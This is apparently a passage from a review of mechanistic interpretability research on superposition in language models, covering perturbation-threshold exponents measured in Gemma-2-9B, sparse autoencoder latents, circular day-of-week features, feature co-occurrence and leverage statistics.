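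They rotated the residual stream slightly towards a chosen direction at an early layer and measured how much it changed near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect, but beyond a certain angle the change grew quickly. They then repeated the experiment with mixtures of two directions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the parts of the disturbance along the two directions, each divided by the size at which that direction alone crosses a fixed threshold of change. The mixtures that just reach the threshold fit the curve

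s₁^p + s₂^p = 1.

If p = 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters. If p is larger, the model reacts more strongly to each direction alone than to a mixture of the same size. The response with p = 2 is a quadratic form, which can single out at most n directions, so a model that protects more than n features needs a larger exponent.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took likely feature directions from three sources: the average difference between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", common latents from a sparse autoencoder, and directions that another method had selected for their large effect on later layers. The next table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

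| Type of direction | Mean exponent p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched sentences | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions selected for their effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

Differences between random texts are the best control, because they come from real activations but do not correspond to a shared concept. The result for matched sentences held in all six models, at other layers, and with other measures of change. Rotating the matched-sentence directions towards random ones gradually lowered p to 2.

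The effect is small, however. If two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a disturbance along one of them to have the same effect. For p = 2.42 that is 6% larger, compared with 41% if each direction had a completely independent threshold. Imperfect guesses about the features could explain part of the difference. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

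An exponent above 2 does not prove that a model uses superposition, because a layer whose features all had orthogonal directions and separate thresholds would also produce one. The matched sentences gave only 33 directions, far fewer than the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream, so the experiment did not test whether the model protects more directions than it has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possibility, that normal activations lie on a curved surface and later layers move disturbed activations back onto it. In preliminary experiments, they found directions with a high exponent that did not behave like features.

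### How well the theory's assumptions fit

The theory mostly assumes that activations are sums of feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give an example in which this works. When Gemma-2-9B's activations were moved in a "poverty" direction and a "female" direction together, the model continued a sentence with a story about a homeless woman. But some concepts need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and others found in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Changing the position on the circle altered the models' answers to simple questions about dates.

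Such circles make it hard to count features. If the seven days are separate features spaced evenly in a plane, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, which looks like severe interference, but there is no interference if the circle is a single two-dimensional feature. An autoencoder has to cover the circle with separate directions, and the number it uses may depend on the size of its dictionary. F may therefore have no definite value for a language model.

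The evidence that few features are active is also indirect. The GPT-2 autoencoder and the Gemma autoencoders with 160 active latents each used about 0.2% of their latents on an average input. But researchers control this percentage through the training penalty or a fixed limit, so it does not measure the model's own sparsity. The fully trained Gemma autoencoder still left 15% of the variance unexplained.

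Features are not independent. Every text about border collies is also about dogs, and words on the same topic appear together. In 2024 Yuxiao Li and others found that autoencoder latents that activate in the same documents also tend to have similar directions, and that latents for code and mathematics form their own cluster. This resembles the clusters of related words in Prieto and colleagues' toy networks. Because related features occur together and tend to have similar directions, estimates based on random sets of active features may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for real text.

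The assumption that fits language models worst is that all features are equally important. Liu and colleagues found that the i-th most common token has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/i. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 1,000 most common would then make up about two thirds of all text. In their toy networks, common features had longer vectors and smaller overlaps than rare ones. The predictions of equal codeword lengths and equal neuron loads assume that features are equally common, so in language models they are reasonable only among features of similar frequency and importance.

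### Codeword lengths and neuron loads

The weights of the network with 50 neurons and 100 features in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* were clearly separated into large and small, which made its codeword lengths easy to count. None of these language model studies counted them. Most examined directions in the residual stream, where codewords have little meaning because no ReLU or similar function acts on each entry separately.

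The closest available measurement is Borobia and colleagues' work on leverage, which describes how evenly features share a layer's dimensions. In the 40 published matrices, the standard deviation of leverage was 9% to 47% of its mean, compared with 0.5% to 2% for random codes of the same sizes. By this measure, the language models' codes are less regular than random codes, while the codewords of the 50-neuron network were more regular. The interference ratio R also varies widely between layers. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer.

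Leverage does not depend on which neurons a feature uses, so it cannot be used to answer the question. Features with equally long codewords can have unequal leverage. The spread in leverage also depends on the autoencoder. For one layer of Pythia-160m, it rose from 28% to 47% as the dictionary grew from about 5 to 85 directions per dimension.

A direct test would use the feed-forward layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Researchers would first have to check whether a feature's weights on these neurons fall into two clear groups, because otherwise the length of the feature's codeword depends on an arbitrary cutoff. They could then compare the spread of lengths and loads among features of similar frequency with the spread in a random table that has the same number of large weights.
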